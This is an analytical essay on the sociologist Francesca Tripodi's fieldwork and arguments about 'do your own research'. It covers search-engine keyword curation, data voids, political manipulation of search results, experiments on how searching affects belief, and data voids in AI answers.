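# Francesca Tripodi on media literacy and "do your own research"

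## What Tripodi argues and the fieldwork behind it

"Do your own research" is common advice to distrust headlines about political claims and look the claims up yourself. Francesca Tripodi, a sociologist at the University of North Carolina (UNC) at Chapel Hill, argues that most people do not know how search engines rank results, while those who spread conspiracy theories or manipulate politics know it very well. These manipulators publish material, tag it with chosen words, and then urge the public to search for those words. "It's not the research itself that's the problem," Tripodi told the journalist Bob Sullivan in *The problem with ‘Do your own research’* (2022).

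According to UNC, Tripodi earned a doctorate in sociology at the University of Virginia and taught at James Madison University before moving to Chapel Hill. Her profile from the International Panel on the Information Environment says she has appeared twice before the US Senate Judiciary Committee to explain how people game search results. In a 2023 podcast from the Center for Media at Risk, she said she studies the gap between how programmers expect people to use a technology and how people actually use it. She does not consider herself a disinformation researcher. She said that whether a claim is true matters, but that checking it is not her job.

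Media literacy, the classroom form of the advice Tripodi examines, teaches people to find, analyze and evaluate information from many sources. After the 2016 US election, many commentators recommended it as the cure for "fake news", believing that false stories had tricked people into voting for Donald Trump. Tripodi went to Virginia and met Trump voters who already questioned the coverage, went to the source and looked things up, as media literacy advises.

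### How a search engine orders pages

Google describes three stages of search in its guide for website owners. Programs called crawlers follow links from known pages to new ones and download what they find. Google then analyzes each page's text, title and tags (such as the written descriptions of images) and stores the result in an index, a very large database. When someone types a query, Google searches the index for matching pages and ranks them by hundreds of factors. Nobody can pay for a higher ranking.

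Google's *Automatically generating and ranking results*, a plainer account for the public, lists some of those factors: the words of the query, the relevance and usability of the page, the expertise of the source, and the searcher's location and settings. Freshness counts more for current news. Ranking therefore involves more than matching words, and expert sources have an advantage. But a page has to match the query before the other factors can count, and whoever writes the page chooses its words.

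Search engine optimization means writing, tagging and linking pages so that they rank high for particular words, and ordinary businesses do it every day. Tripodi told Sullivan that candidates are using it as intended when they put their campaign website at the top of searches for their own name. She objects to political operators inventing a conspiracy, tagging it with an obscure person's name, and driving people to search for that name. The search engine then counts the resulting clicks, and the links the operators place between their own pages, as signs of quality. The tactic is easiest when little or nothing else has been written about a phrase, a situation researchers call a data void.

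Tripodi said in Nieman Lab's *From Bible study to Google* (2018) that people "think about Google weighing facts instead of ranking results."

### Eight months in Virginia

Her evidence for that comes mainly from 2017, when Virginia was electing a governor. As Tripodi recounts in *Searching for Alternative Facts* (2018), she joined a chapter of the National Federation of Republican Women and a college Republican group, in two cities of roughly 50,000 to 100,000 people near the Blue Ridge Mountains. From May 2017 to January 2018 she spent hundreds of hours at meetings, fundraisers, phone banks, barbecues, church services and Bible studies, and recited the Pledge of Allegiance seventeen times.

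She also held interviews and focus groups with thirty people, fourteen men and sixteen women, aged eighteen to seventy. The interviews lasted one to two hours. Afterwards she connected with the participants on Facebook, using an account she had set up for the project, and followed the news they liked, shared or commented on.

She used all this to list the outlets these people trusted. She told Sullivan that she then got all her own news from that list for four months. She began a formal content analysis only after that, using her field notes and transcripts of the shows she had been listening to. She immersed herself first so that she would recognize the themes and recurring stories as a regular listener would.

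On the day of the June primary, Tripodi asked hundreds of voters leaving the polls how they had learned about their candidate, and again and again they said, "I Googled it." When she asked what that meant, most looked blank, and one elderly woman mimed typing on a keyboard. In the interviews, she asked people to explain how they did their own research, and every one of them began with a Google query. Phoebe (all the names are pseudonyms) read the first three to five articles, reasoning that the top results must be the most clicked. Sean, a student, said Google "works as a fact checker". Silas, another student, admitted that he assumes the first thing he sees is true. Few if any of the participants could accurately describe how Google ranks pages, though this impression, while consistent, comes from conversations because Tripodi didn't test anyone.

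### Scriptural inference

The report's main idea is that before people searched online, they practiced what Tripodi calls scriptural inference. They read the news as a Bible study group reads scripture, paying close attention to the original text and distrusting anyone who offered to interpret it.

She saw it most directly when a college student took her to a Bible study at a megachurch. Thirty people (forty, in an earlier account) spent an hour on about twenty lines of the Bible and applied them to their own lives. The pastor then picked out a few lines of the new tax reform bill, and the group considered how the changes might benefit someone who works for a large organization and hurt a local farmer. Everyone was to go home, read the bill, and "do our own research" on what it would change before turning to the press coverage.

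Participants treated political speech in the same way. Andrew, a congressional staffer, followed outlets from NPR to Fox News to Al Jazeera, but he tried to watch each event live or find a bare transcript before reading any commentary. "They all lie in one way or the other," he concluded. Others compared Trump's speeches with the coverage and took clipped quotations or loose paraphrases as proof that an outlet was fake. The method was little help when a story had no original text. Several participants dismissed the investigation into Russian interference because they had seen no documents.

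This is why Tripodi says these voters already practice media literacy. In *The faith filter* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2018), she said they were "extraordinarily media literate". People can be media literate in this sense and still reach false conclusions. In *The last word*, a warm review of Tripodi's later book, the media scholar Julia Lesage points out that the textual analysis she learned and teaches considers conventions and historical setting, whereas scriptural reading strips out the context. She is right, and this narrows Tripodi's point but doesn't refute it. A full course in textual analysis would teach Andrew something new, but the popular advice to read widely, check the original and think for yourself would not, because he already does that.

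People who trust exact words also type exact words into Google, and Tripodi saw how this could affect their results during a shift at a phone bank. Her call script included the claim that Ralph Northam, the Democratic candidate for governor, had approved $1.4 million in public money for a fake Chinese company. When she asked the organizer what she could send to people who doubted it, he said they could "Google it!" She searched for "Northam Fake Chinese Company" and got a local newspaper article, pieces about who was behind the advertisement that made the claim, and a FactCheck.org page on what the advertisement left out. When she added "1.4million", a figure from the advertisement, the results became Republican-leaning. She found a similar split after Trump called for the firing of football players who knelt during the national anthem. "NFL ratings down" returned headlines about falling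 viewership, while "NFL ratings up" returned headlines about loyal fans.

Tripodi ran this handful of searches herself, and she concedes that her own search history may have affected the results. However, the computer scientist Christo Wilson and colleagues, whose work CJR describes, found that Google's main results are generally the same for everyone using one language in one country, apart from certain local queries. If so, the different wording, rather than her search history, probably produced the different results. Tripodi has since moved away from the term "filter bubble", which suggests that software does the sorting, and told the Center for Media at Risk that people live on "parallel internets" of their own making. A bigger limitation is that she reports only her own searches, so she cannot say how often her participants typed phrases like these or what results they got.

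### From the essay to the book

Tripodi published the argument in three stages, giving search more space each time. The first, a February 2018 essay called *Alternative Facts, Alternative Truths*, is almost entirely about reading. It tells the story of the Bible study and the tax bill, and concludes that upper-middle-class conservatives voted for Trump after following a lot of news and deciding that journalists were twisting his words, not because fake news had "fooled" them.

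The report followed that spring. It added the Google searches and a long analysis of PragerU, which makes five-minute conservative videos. According to Tripodi, PragerU designs them for people who want facts to check. She told Nieman Lab at the time that the Google section was the "most under-developed" part of the research and that she hoped to develop it in a book.

*The Propagandists' Playbook* was published in August 2022. It adds media immersion, content analysis and metadata scraped from the web to the observations and interviews, according to *SILS Assistant Professor Francesca Tripodi Publishes New Research* (UNC School of Information and Library Science, 2022). Its chapters follow seven steps that a propagandist would take, which Lanuza (2023) sets out in a review for the *International Journal of Communication*. The propagandist first gets to know the audience, then builds a network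 that includes churches, schools and broadcasting. The third step is to adopt the audience's own form of media literacy, with its facts without context and its original texts. The propagandist then learns how information flows through Google, sets traps by taking over keywords (which Tripodi calls "keyword curation"), and gives old ideas new labels. The last step is to close the loop by having pundits promote one another, so that a listener who looks for a second opinion hears the same one.

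The book makes a more serious accusation than the earlier report. The report already accused PragerU and Fox News of preying on their audience's habits, but it described Google and YouTube as exposing people to extreme material unintentionally, and most of its pages were about readers. The book's subtitle, *How Conservative Elites Manipulate Search and Threaten Democracy*, makes a claim about what powerful people intend. Time spent with a women's club in Virginia cannot establish that claim, so the evidence has to come from the content analysis and the metadata. Lanuza, who admires the book, complains that it never makes clear who the elites are. They might be billionaires or pundits, and they might invent the stories or only amplify them. The complaint matters more than Lanuza allows, because without an answer it is hard to tell a coordinated campaign from many outlets using the same marketing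 techniques.

### A small sample of well-off conservatives

The sample was small, with thirty people in two cities, and it was not typical even of Republicans. Tripodi reports that all but one participant had a college degree or were working on one, and that everyone aged 27 or over owned a home. The groups were almost entirely white. Many participants had knocked on doors or made calls for Trump, which most voters never do for any candidate.

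Tripodi openly told the Center for Media at Risk that the people she interviewed were "not poor at all". The sample helps one part of her argument, because if educated people who follow a dozen outlets still treat Google as a neutral judge, lack of schooling cannot be the whole explanation. But the sample cannot show what share of conservatives read this way, and when Tripodi extends the pattern to Mike Pence and Ted Cruz, she relies on their speeches and public positions.

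Tripodi did not interview a comparison group of liberals, as she volunteered to Nieman Lab. She argues that misunderstanding Google has nothing to do with ideology, and that conservative media producers are the ones she saw exploiting the misunderstanding. The first claim is plausible, but her fieldwork provides no evidence for it. Nor can the fieldwork show that conservatives are easier to steer than anyone else. Lanuza thinks her observations apply to nationalist and hyperpartisan movements outside the United States, but fieldwork in Virginia cannot confirm that either.

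The link to Bible study also has a weakness, because people who like close reading may simply be drawn to both scripture and politics. Tripodi had noticed people insisting on "the words" before a colleague remarked that it sounded like Bible study. She then asked who attended one, and "a bunch of them did", though she does not claim that all such conservatives go. The pastor with the tax bill shows the habit passing from scripture to politics on only one occasion. *American Constitutional Faith and the Politics of Hermeneutics* (2019) offers some independent support. Two surveys in that paper tie the way Americans interpret the Constitution partly to the way they prefer to interpret the Bible. In an experiment, changing a clergy member's reading of a biblical passage changed how respondents interpreted both texts. So the habit can transfer, at least to the Constitution, though the experiment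 did not cover news.

In the Patheos post *Fundamentalism and Fake News*, a religion blogger suspects that much of this is ordinary confirmation bias. The blogger observes that conservatives treat slight differences in wording between news reports as evidence of fakery, but that it is not clear they explore the differences between reports of what Jesus said when they read the Bible. The description "extraordinarily media literate" is also hard to reconcile with research quoted in the post, which found that religious fundamentalists were more likely than others to believe fake news, largely because they did less analytic thinking.

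Tripodi concedes in a footnote that her participants may not have gone back to the original speeches at all. She therefore recorded how people describe and justify their checking. Ethnography is good at capturing this but poor at measuring the effect of the checking. She did not measure participants' beliefs before and after a search, so the fieldwork cannot show whether Googling changed their minds or only supplied links for what they already thought.

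## How a suggested search leads to planted results

In Virginia, Tripodi met voters who trusted Google to settle political questions. In her later work, she explains how others can exploit that trust, through a process that starts with the words people already use.

### Worldview picks the words

Some searches, such as how many meters are in a mile, give everyone the same answer. In a 2024 talk to librarians, published as *Data Voids and Echo Chambers* (Tripodi and Moeller, 2025), Tripodi said that political searches are different because they begin from what the sociologist Arlie Hochschild calls a deep story. People hear such a story so often, at the dinner table or in a church group, that it feels true whether or not the facts support it. They also have their own words for telling it, which Tripodi calls an ideological dialect.

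Tripodi showed the librarians two searches about the same subject. "Noncitizen voting rights Washington State" returned pages from the Washington secretary of state and from King County. "Illegal alien voter fraud Spokane WA" returned mainly a newspaper article about illegal voting that was almost two decades old. Tripodi said the comparison was not scientific. The two queries also concern different things, one the law and the other a crime, so even a neutral librarian would answer them differently. The football searches from 2017 make a better comparison, because "NFL ratings down" and "NFL ratings up" differ by only one word. Someone checking Trump's claim that the protests were hurting ratings would naturally type "down".

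Tripodi and her student Aashka Dave later watched fifty-two people search in five North Carolina libraries, on a laptop with no user profile. They asked each to imagine a friend considering an abortion. Those who supported the friend typed nearly identical queries, such as "Planned Parenthood" or "abortion near me", while those who did not support her looked for adoption, counseling and other alternatives. The study is better evidence that opinions shape queries, although the researchers had told people to search from their own point of view.

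### Choosing a phrase and tagging it

Anyone who knows a group's dialect can guess what its members will search for. The easiest phrases to capture are data voids, which few people have written about. Michael Golebiewski, who works on Microsoft's search engine Bing, coined the term in 2018, according to *Data Voids*, which he wrote with danah boyd, the founder of the research institute Data & Society. In the institute's *Making Sense of Data Voids* (2024), boyd recalled that they had noticed the problem in 2016, when people in online forums were discussing how to beat Google by capturing rarely used terms. Companies had long done something similar with brand names to bring customers to one website, but these groups surrounded a term with many pages so that a curious visitor would wander from one to the next. Search engines at the time always tried to return results, even when there were no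 good ones.

Some voids open by accident. In *The Fragmentation of Truth* (2019), boyd described Sutherland Springs, a Texas town that apparently nobody had searched for in the two years before a gunman attacked its church in November 2017. The first people to look it up found property listings and census figures. Far-right groups rushed to fill the void with posts blaming Antifa, a loose movement of anti-fascist activists. A Newsweek journalist exposed the campaign, but Google cut the headline short, so for three days searchers saw "Antifa Responsible for Sutherland Springs Murders" without the attribution to far-right media.

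People can also create a void by inventing a term. Nieman Lab's *Watch your language* (2019) quotes Golebiewski and boyd as saying that manipulators coin a phrase, create many pages around it, and only then push it into the mainstream. Golebiewski and boyd consider such phrases harder for search engines to handle than outdated or offensive terms. Tripodi calls choosing or coining a phrase and tagging content with it "keyword curation".

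Tripodi and a data scientist collected the tags that political YouTube channels attach to their own videos. Fox News was 6.7 times more likely than MSNBC to use the tag "AOC", the nickname of the Democratic representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Tripodi said in Salon's *How the right is winning the hashtag wars* (2022) that PragerU used "feminism" on more videos than "conservative". Tripodi and Marwick (2023) wrote in *CITAP Statement to the Jan 6 Select Committee*, prepared for the congressional inquiry into the attack on the US Capitol, that the conservative commentator Steven Crowder preferred "liberal" or "left" to "conservative" or "right". They say the sample was ten conservative and eight progressive channels, but Tripodi told Salon it was ten of each.

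Tripodi concludes that conservative producers understand tagging and that creators on the left "had no idea how tagging worked". The tags are weak evidence for that. A video attacking feminism may be tagged "feminism" because that is its subject, and Fox may tag "AOC" often because it often talks about Ocasio-Cortez. Tripodi's figures also don't show what effect tagging has. When she googled "AOC" on July 9, 2019, the top stories came from Fox News and the New York Post, and she attributed this to tagging. But the tags she had collected came from YouTube videos, not from news stories on Google.

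A 2004 contest suggests that links and reputation can matter more than technical skill. Search specialists competed to rank first on Google for "nigritude ultramarine", a phrase that had not appeared on the web. The blogger Anil Dash beat them with a single post because Dash already had a well-regarded blog and asked its readers to link to the post. The post was still the top result fifteen years later. The contest fits another part of Tripodi's account better than the tags do. She told the librarians that filling the web with pages is not enough, and that keyword curation depends on a large network outside the internet, including radio and television.

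### Broadcasting the phrase

That network repeats a curated phrase until audiences search for it, a tactic Tripodi calls strategic signaling. Her main example is Nellie Ohr, whose husband was a Justice Department official. Ohr had worked for Fusion GPS, the research firm behind a disputed dossier on Trump. Tripodi told Salon that conservative sites published a series of articles that made Ohr part of an alleged coup against Trump. The articles linked to one another, and many shared copied text. Fox News then picked up the allegations.

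During Trump's first impeachment, the Republican representative Devin Nunes said in his opening remarks that people should be paying attention to Nellie Ohr instead. Tripodi and Marwick report that a search for her name returned results from Fox News, Fox Business, the Daily Caller and the Washington Examiner, and that the first seven results all came from conservative sources.

This is Tripodi's clearest case, because the name was obscure, the coverage came from one side, and a politician repeated the name to a national audience. But she does not say how many people searched for it afterwards. Nunes may simply have wanted to accuse Ohr, and the accusation would have sent people to the same pages whether or not he was thinking about Google.

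Sometimes opponents of a conspiracy theory spread the phrase that leads people to it. After the 2012 shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School, conspiracy theorists began calling people who spoke about it on television "crisis actors", performers hired to fake a massacre, and they made videos about the idea for years. After the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, Anderson Cooper of CNN asked the student David Hogg about the theory so that Hogg could deny it. More people then searched for the term, and nearly every search showed the conspiracy theorists' material first until videos debunking it began to overtake it.

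### Trusting what you find

Tripodi thinks people value an answer more after searching for it because they worked to find it. She calls this the IKEA effect of misinformation, after research by Michael Norton, Daniel Mochon and Dan Ariely showing that people value furniture more when they have assembled it themselves. A commentator who says "don't trust us, go online and Google it for yourself" sounds modest and gives listeners a task. They then go on what Tripodi calls a scavenger hunt, without realizing that the people who sent them have already written and vetted what they will find.

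The idea is plausible, but Tripodi extends it from furniture to beliefs by analogy. Testing whether people believe a claim more after finding it themselves requires experiments.

Tripodi and Marwick illustrate the process with Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican representative who told the House in February 2021 how she discovered QAnon, the conspiracy theory that Trump is fighting a ring of Satan-worshipping pedophiles among Democratic elites. Greene distrusted the news about Trump and Russia, began looking things up on Google, and came across QAnon at the end of 2017. Tripodi and Marwick connect her searches with "collusion delusion", a phrase that the political consultant Roger Stone coined on Fox News in May 2018 and that later appeared among Google's suggested searches. But the phrase cannot have led Greene to QAnon, because she found it several months before Stone coined the phrase.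 She may have followed the broader story that the Russia investigation was a fraud.

### "Stop the steal", 2016 to 2021

The slogan "stop the steal" shows how these steps can combine over several years. In her 2024 talk, Tripodi summarized the deep story behind it: outsiders are trying to steal our elections, and if we don't push back we will lose the America we love. The story is much older than the slogan. When Black men first voted after the Civil War, they elected a record number of Black representatives, and allegations of fraud followed. In 1981 the Republican National Committee sent armed off-duty police officers to patrol polling places in Black and Hispanic neighborhoods.

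Tripodi used Google Trends, which measures a term's share of all searches in a given place and period on a scale from 0 to 100, to trace the slogan. She found a small blip in searches just before the 2016 presidential election. Tweets with the hashtag at the time claimed that the billionaire George Soros had paid to rig the vote, that "illegal aliens" were voting, and that voting machines were unreliable. Stone supported the movement and encouraged groups in contested areas to talk to voters as they left the polls. A second blip came around the 2018 elections.

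Trump took up the story in May 2020, tweeting that voting by mail would produce "the greatest Rigged Election in history". According to Tripodi, searches for "stop the steal" peaked right before the November election, dipped afterwards, and rose sharply again just before January 6, 2021. Facebook groups that had formed to oppose Covid closures adopted the slogan after the election and organized rallies. In the last days before January 6, Google suggested "steal rally" to people who typed "stop the", and the results directed them to the nearest rally. On January 6, Trump told the crowd in Washington that his supporters had invented the phrase.

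The slogan fits Tripodi's account of deep stories and strategic signaling well. The same accusations circulated in 2016 and 2020, and by the second election the president was repeating them. Her argument about search is less convincing. Tripodi gives no tagging figures for the phrase, and by January 2021 so many news organizations had written about it that it was no longer a data void. She says its promoters could "trick search", but a search engine would also direct people to the nearest concert if enough of them were looking for it. People looking for a rally had probably already made up their minds. The Trends figures also include searches by journalists, opponents and people who were just curious.

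### When a failed hashtag looks like proof

Tripodi, Garcia and Marwick (2023), in *'Do your own research'*, extend the argument from search engines to other tools people can use to check a claim. They use the idea of an affordance, which is something a technology lets people do, or that people think it lets them do. Affordance activation means prompting an audience to use a platform feature in a way that seems to confirm a claim.

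Their first case began the day after Twitter banned Trump on January 8, 2021. The co-founder of The Federalist, a conservative magazine, tweeted that Twitter would not let people hashtag 1984, the title of George Orwell's novel about a government that controls speech. A hashtag normally becomes a link to every other tweet that uses it. Followers typed #1984, saw that no link appeared, and reported this in replies and retweets. Soon "1984" was trending, and anyone who clicked on it found either the original tweet or other people repeating the test.

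Twitter did not turn any hashtag made only of digits into a link, so #1984 failed for the same reason as #2021 and #123, not because Twitter was censoring Orwell. Someone eventually explained this and posted a working #NineteenEightyFour. The correction received a little over 1,000 likes, while the original tweet had 20,000 likes and 12,000 retweets.

The followers did check, and what they observed was true, but they had nothing to compare it with. Trying one other number would have revealed the rule. The tweet gave them no reason to try one, and each new failure seemed to support the larger claim that technology companies silence conservatives.

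The second case is Google Scholar, a search engine for academic work. It automatically collects papers from the web that meet simple formatting requirements, such as a large title and a bibliography, so it includes articles from *The Occidental Quarterly*, a white supremacist magazine that presents itself as a scholarly journal. Some respectable researchers then cite these articles without reading them properly. For example, two anti-racist papers cited one for the concept of "pigmentocracy", a society ranked by skin color, although the article's author argued that such societies are good. Citations like these raise the article's ranking in later searches.

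In the third case, QAnon followers claimed that the furniture retailer Wayfair was trafficking children. They told skeptics to enter Wayfair product numbers, along with a few extra letters, into the Russian search engine Yandex. Disturbing pictures of children came up, as they would have with any other number, because Yandex showed material from a Russian site that most search engines block. Tripodi had told Salon a year earlier that people who don't think about their keywords will get largely the same information from any search engine, but in this case the choice of engine mattered a great deal.

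Tripodi, Garcia and Marwick say their data cannot show whether the people who started these claims understood the technology, and they allow that whoever wrote the #1984 tweet may not have known the rule about digits. This is more cautious about intent than the subtitle of Tripodi's book, and it fits the evidence better. The same process can also spread a sincere mistake. Each author chose a case from her own recent research, so the three cases explain how this happens but not how often.

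### The dispute over Google's political bias

While Tripodi was arguing that conservatives benefited greatly from search, many conservatives believed that Google was working against them. A Senate Judiciary subcommittee heard both views on July 16, 2019, at a hearing titled *Google and Censorship through Search Engines*, chaired by the Republican senator Ted Cruz.

Dennis Prager, the co-founder of PragerU, complained that YouTube, which Google owns, had restricted 56 of PragerU's 320 five-minute videos. Prager (2019), in *Statement by Dennis Prager to Senate Committee*, said that families who filter out pornography and violence could not see these videos and that schools and libraries could not show them. One was about the Ten Commandments. Prager said Google had never explained the restrictions, and he concluded that the reason was PragerU's conservative perspective.

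Karan Bhatia, Google's vice president for government affairs, denied any political bias. In *Testimony of Karan Bhatia* (2019), he described Restricted Mode as an optional setting that hides more mature content only from the very small share of viewers who turn it on. He admitted that YouTube's moderation sometimes makes mistakes.

Tripodi took Google's side on this point. In her written testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, she noted that PragerU had more than 2.2 million YouTube subscribers and that a search for its name brought up its own website and accounts. "If content is readily available, it is not being suppressed," she argued. PragerU clearly had a huge audience, and Prager spoke of a billion views a year. But Tripodi's standard is hard to reconcile with her own work, which depends on the idea that people trust whatever comes first. If position matters that much, a company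 could suppress a page by moving it down the results without removing it. Prager had shown that YouTube restricted many of PragerU's videos, but not that it did so for political reasons. To show political bias, he needed to know how often YouTube restricted liberal videos on similar subjects, and none of the three witnesses supplied that comparison in their written statements.

Tripodi told the senators that Robert Epstein, a research psychologist, argues that Google returns more liberal-leaning content and that its results could sway elections. He based this on a controlled experiment with independent voters, in which he chose their search queries in advance. Tripodi agreed that Google has a great deal of power, because people overwhelmingly trust it to be neutral. But she called the fixed queries a methodological error because they leave out the biases already present in the words people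 choose themselves.

Tripodi is right that an experiment with fixed queries cannot show what people see when they search for themselves. But if everyone types whatever they like, a researcher cannot tell whether the words or the search engine caused a difference in the results. A fairer test of Google would use a fixed set of queries that includes phrases typical of the left and of the right. Tripodi's objection does not rule out bias in the ranking, since a search engine could favor one side while its users also chose words that favored their own.

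The same objection applies to the best evidence that Bhatia offered for Google, a study by *The Economist*, because the magazine, like Epstein, chose the search terms itself. It searched Google for 31 terms on every day of 2018 and collected 175,000 links to news sources. It then compared each site's share of the results with a prediction based on how much the site published, how many people it reached and how accurate it was, and found no political bias. This was much stronger evidence than Bhatia's figures on senators' YouTube channels, which mostly show how many people watched them.

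## What experiments show about searching, belief and AI answers

Tripodi objected to Epstein's experiment because he chose the search terms himself. In their North Carolina study, she and Aashka Dave let people choose their own, and the results did not always suit the person searching.

### What people type and what comes back

A little over half of the participants said they would support a friend who wanted to end a pregnancy. A search for "Planned Parenthood near me" returned the nearest Planned Parenthood. But people who typed "abortion near me", or "abortion" and the name of their state, got results and maps full of crisis pregnancy centers, which do not provide abortions and try to talk people out of having one. Tripodi and Dave (2023), in *Abortion Near Me?*, conclude that people's position on abortion was the main influence on whether they found accurate information, but that search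 engine optimization and advertising also made it harder to find. The sample was small, with 42 people according to the abstract and 52 according to what Tripodi told the librarians.

Keyword curation explains this result better than the idea of "parallel internets", which does not explain why the supporters found the other side's pages when they searched with their own side's words. A group that wants to change people's minds has good reason to make its pages appear in searches for the words its opponents use.

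The ads people see can also vary with their income. For *Dangerous by Design*, the Tech Transparency Project ran fifteen abortion searches from accounts posing as women with different incomes. In Phoenix, crisis pregnancy centers placed 56% of the ads shown to the woman with a low or average income, but only 7% of those shown to the high-income woman. The searches used the same words, so wording cannot explain the difference. Google can also change the ordinary results for the same query. Mejova, Gracyk and Robertson (2022) found that its results for abortion searches improved significantly after a major algorithm update.

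*The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies with 9,906 people, mostly on subjects where opinions are less firm than on abortion. Leung and Urminsky did not ask participants to search from their own point of view. In the first study, 768 people rated their beliefs about caffeine, gas prices, crime, nuclear energy, bitcoin and the economic effects of the coronavirus, and then wrote a search query to learn more. An assistant who did not know the hypothesis judged which way each query leaned.

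People's beliefs predicted which way their queries leaned on all six subjects, but only weakly, with correlations between 0.13 and 0.24 (1 would be a perfect match). Most queries did not lean, and even on the coronavirus only 34% did. The correlation rose to 0.34 when another 713 people chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about. Only 8% of them said they had worded the query to confirm what they already believed, which supports Tripodi's view that people build their own bubbles without realizing it.

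The search results had a much stronger effect on beliefs. Leung and Urminsky randomly assigned 1,658 people to google one of two opposite phrases, such as "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad". Afterwards the two groups' beliefs differed on every subject, by 0.29 standard deviations on crime and by 1.39, a very large difference, on nuclear energy. The researchers then showed 251 people identical results under different search phrases and found no difference in belief, so the results had changed people's minds. In a further study, 346 Dutch students searched for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine and then picked an energy drink to take home. Of those who had read about benefits, 52% took the caffeinated one, compared with 36% of those who had read about risks.

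These experiments assigned people their search phrases, however. When 751 people wrote their own queries about caffeine, half saw results for their own words and half saw results for "caffeine health benefits and risks". Each extra point of belief before the search predicted 0.64 extra points afterwards among people who saw results for their own words, and 0.55 among those who saw results for the balanced phrase. People's own wording therefore helped preserve their beliefs, but most of the earlier belief remained in both groups.

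Asking people to search a second time did not help. Broader results changed beliefs, and people rated them as useful and relevant as the results for their own search terms. But the researchers measured only whether beliefs changed, and on a subject full of planted pages, broader results could make them less accurate. Leung told Biz New Orleans that the team still has to work out when broadening exposes people to more inaccurate content.

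### Checking a false story

No one can score a searcher's opinion of caffeine or nuclear energy as right or wrong, because both have good and bad sides. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, instead used news articles that could be judged true or false. They collected the day's most popular articles from mainstream and low-quality sites on both the left and the right, and sent them to Americans, usually within two or three days of publication. Six professional fact-checkers rated the same articles, and the researchers used their most common verdict as the label.

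In two of the five experiments, the researchers randomly chose who would search before judging an article. In the other three, everyone judged an article, searched, and judged it again. The last two columns show how many percentage points searching added to the share of people who rated an article as true.

| Experiment | People who rated a false article | False articles | True articles |
|---|---|---|---|
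| 1. New articles, random groups | 1,748 | +5.7 | +7.2 |
| 2. New articles, before and after | 1,010 | +7.1 | +2.1 (not significant) |
| 3. The same articles months later, before and after | 982 | +6.6 | +4.7 |
| 4. Covid articles, before and after | 386 | +6.7 | +3.0 (not significant) |
| 5. New articles, random groups, searches on Google recorded | 1,072 | +10.7 | +15 |

Searching raised belief in false articles in every experiment. The effects were small by the usual standards (0.12 to 0.21 standard deviations), but they were the opposite of what the advice to search is meant to have. In the second experiment, 17.6% of the people who had correctly called an article false changed their answer to true after searching, while 5.8% of those who had wrongly believed it changed their answer to false. The before-and-after experiments had no group that judged an article twice without searching,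 so a second look may explain part of the change. The first and fifth experiments do not have this problem, so they deserve the most weight.

In the fifth experiment, a browser extension recorded the top ten Google results. Among people checking false articles, 38% saw at least one link to an unreliable news site, compared with 15% of those checking true articles. Belief in the false articles rose among people for whom at least a tenth of the links were unreliable, but not among those who saw only very reliable sites. The theory of data voids predicts this pattern, but the researchers did not assign the results at random, so people who got unreliable results may differ from the others in other ways.

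The queries are the best evidence for Tripodi's account of keywords. About 9% of the searches repeated the article's headline or web address, and 77% of those returned an unreliable site, compared with 21% of the rest. One false article claimed that Covid rules were causing an "engineered famine". Among searches that included "famine", 63% of those that also included "engineered" returned an unreliable site, and none of the others did.

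This is only one article, and the researchers did not ask whether its publisher had chosen the phrase to capture searches. People with lower digital literacy were more likely to copy the headline, while sharing the article's politics had only a weak and statistically uncertain link to getting unreliable results. This fits Tripodi's argument about publishers' phrases better than her argument about ideological dialects, since the people who got bad results may have been using the publisher's words more than their own.

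In both randomized experiments, searching raised belief in true articles more than in false ones, which complicates the warning against searching. Searching may make people more likely to believe whatever they are checking, particularly when the article comes from an obscure site. If so, whether it does more harm than good depends on how often people check false stories rather than true ones. The experiments cannot show this because the researchers chose the articles.

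The labels are also uncertain, because the fact-checkers agreed with one another only moderately. When Aslett and colleagues kept only the articles whose label would stay the same if one fact-checker changed their mind, the effect stayed positive but was no longer statistically significant in two of four experiments. The researchers recorded beliefs soon after the search, so they cannot say whether the change lasted or affected anyone's vote.

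Other researchers have found that searching helps. *Can “Googling” correct misbelief?* reports that online searches reduced false beliefs on average, whatever the searcher's goal. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people watched misleading videos and then looked for information about them. Their average rating of the content's credibility fell from 2.2 to 1.9. They had already rated the videos poorly before searching, which left less room for the search to mislead them. The age of a claim probably matters too, since people have had time to correct old myths. But in the third experiment by Aslett and colleagues, searching raised belief in articles that were months old, so age can't be the whole explanation.

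### Data voids in AI answers

Tripodi spoke about AI search at a panel the week before Google began putting AI-written summaries above its links in May 2024. CSMaP's *Event Recap* (2024) quotes her as saying that data voids are "particularly problematic" in AI search because an answer in a conversational style "just seems more trustworthy". A reader looking at a page of links can at least notice when every source is obscure.

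In the talk she published with Moeller, Tripodi gave the example of a chatbot that people had jokingly asked how many rocks to eat in a day. It replied that geologists recommend one small rock. Tripodi called this silly but a great example of a data void, since hardly anyone writes seriously about eating rocks. Nobody had sent people to search for a planted phrase, though, so the example shows that AI can fill a void with nonsense, but not how easily a propagandist could exploit one.

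Tripodi also worries that gaps in Wikipedia carry over into chatbots, because companies use its data to train them. She and a computer scientist examined four years of proposed deletions on Wikipedia and found that editors wrongly proposed deleting women's biographies more often than men's. The imbalance disappeared for a while after Donna Strickland won the Nobel Prize in Physics and readers discovered that she had no page. Tripodi said that ChatGPT names mostly men when asked for notable scientists or artists. Wikipedia may contribute to this, but so would any history of science, and she described no test that separates their effects.

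Kylan Rutherford and colleagues at New York University tested whether AI search makes data voids worse by comparing Google with Perplexity, an AI tool that looks up current web pages and writes an answer from them. In Siegel Family Endowment's *AI and the Search for Truth*, Rutherford said that when good sources were scarce, Perplexity also raised belief in false stories, but much less than Google did. The increase almost vanished among people who used Perplexity effectively. He gave no figures, and many Perplexity users also checked Google, which makes the comparison less clear. Their checking suggests that people do not always trust a conversational answer.

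Two other comparisons suggest that chatbots are no worse than web search. In the randomized trials reported in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025), with 2,858 people in total, talking to a chatbot reduced belief in misinformation as much as searching the web did. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that chatbots were better than ordinary search links at avoiding falsehoods from foreign states, but that the AI summaries at the top of search pages were worse than the links. Tripodi's concern therefore seems better founded for the summaries, which people see without choosing to use AI.

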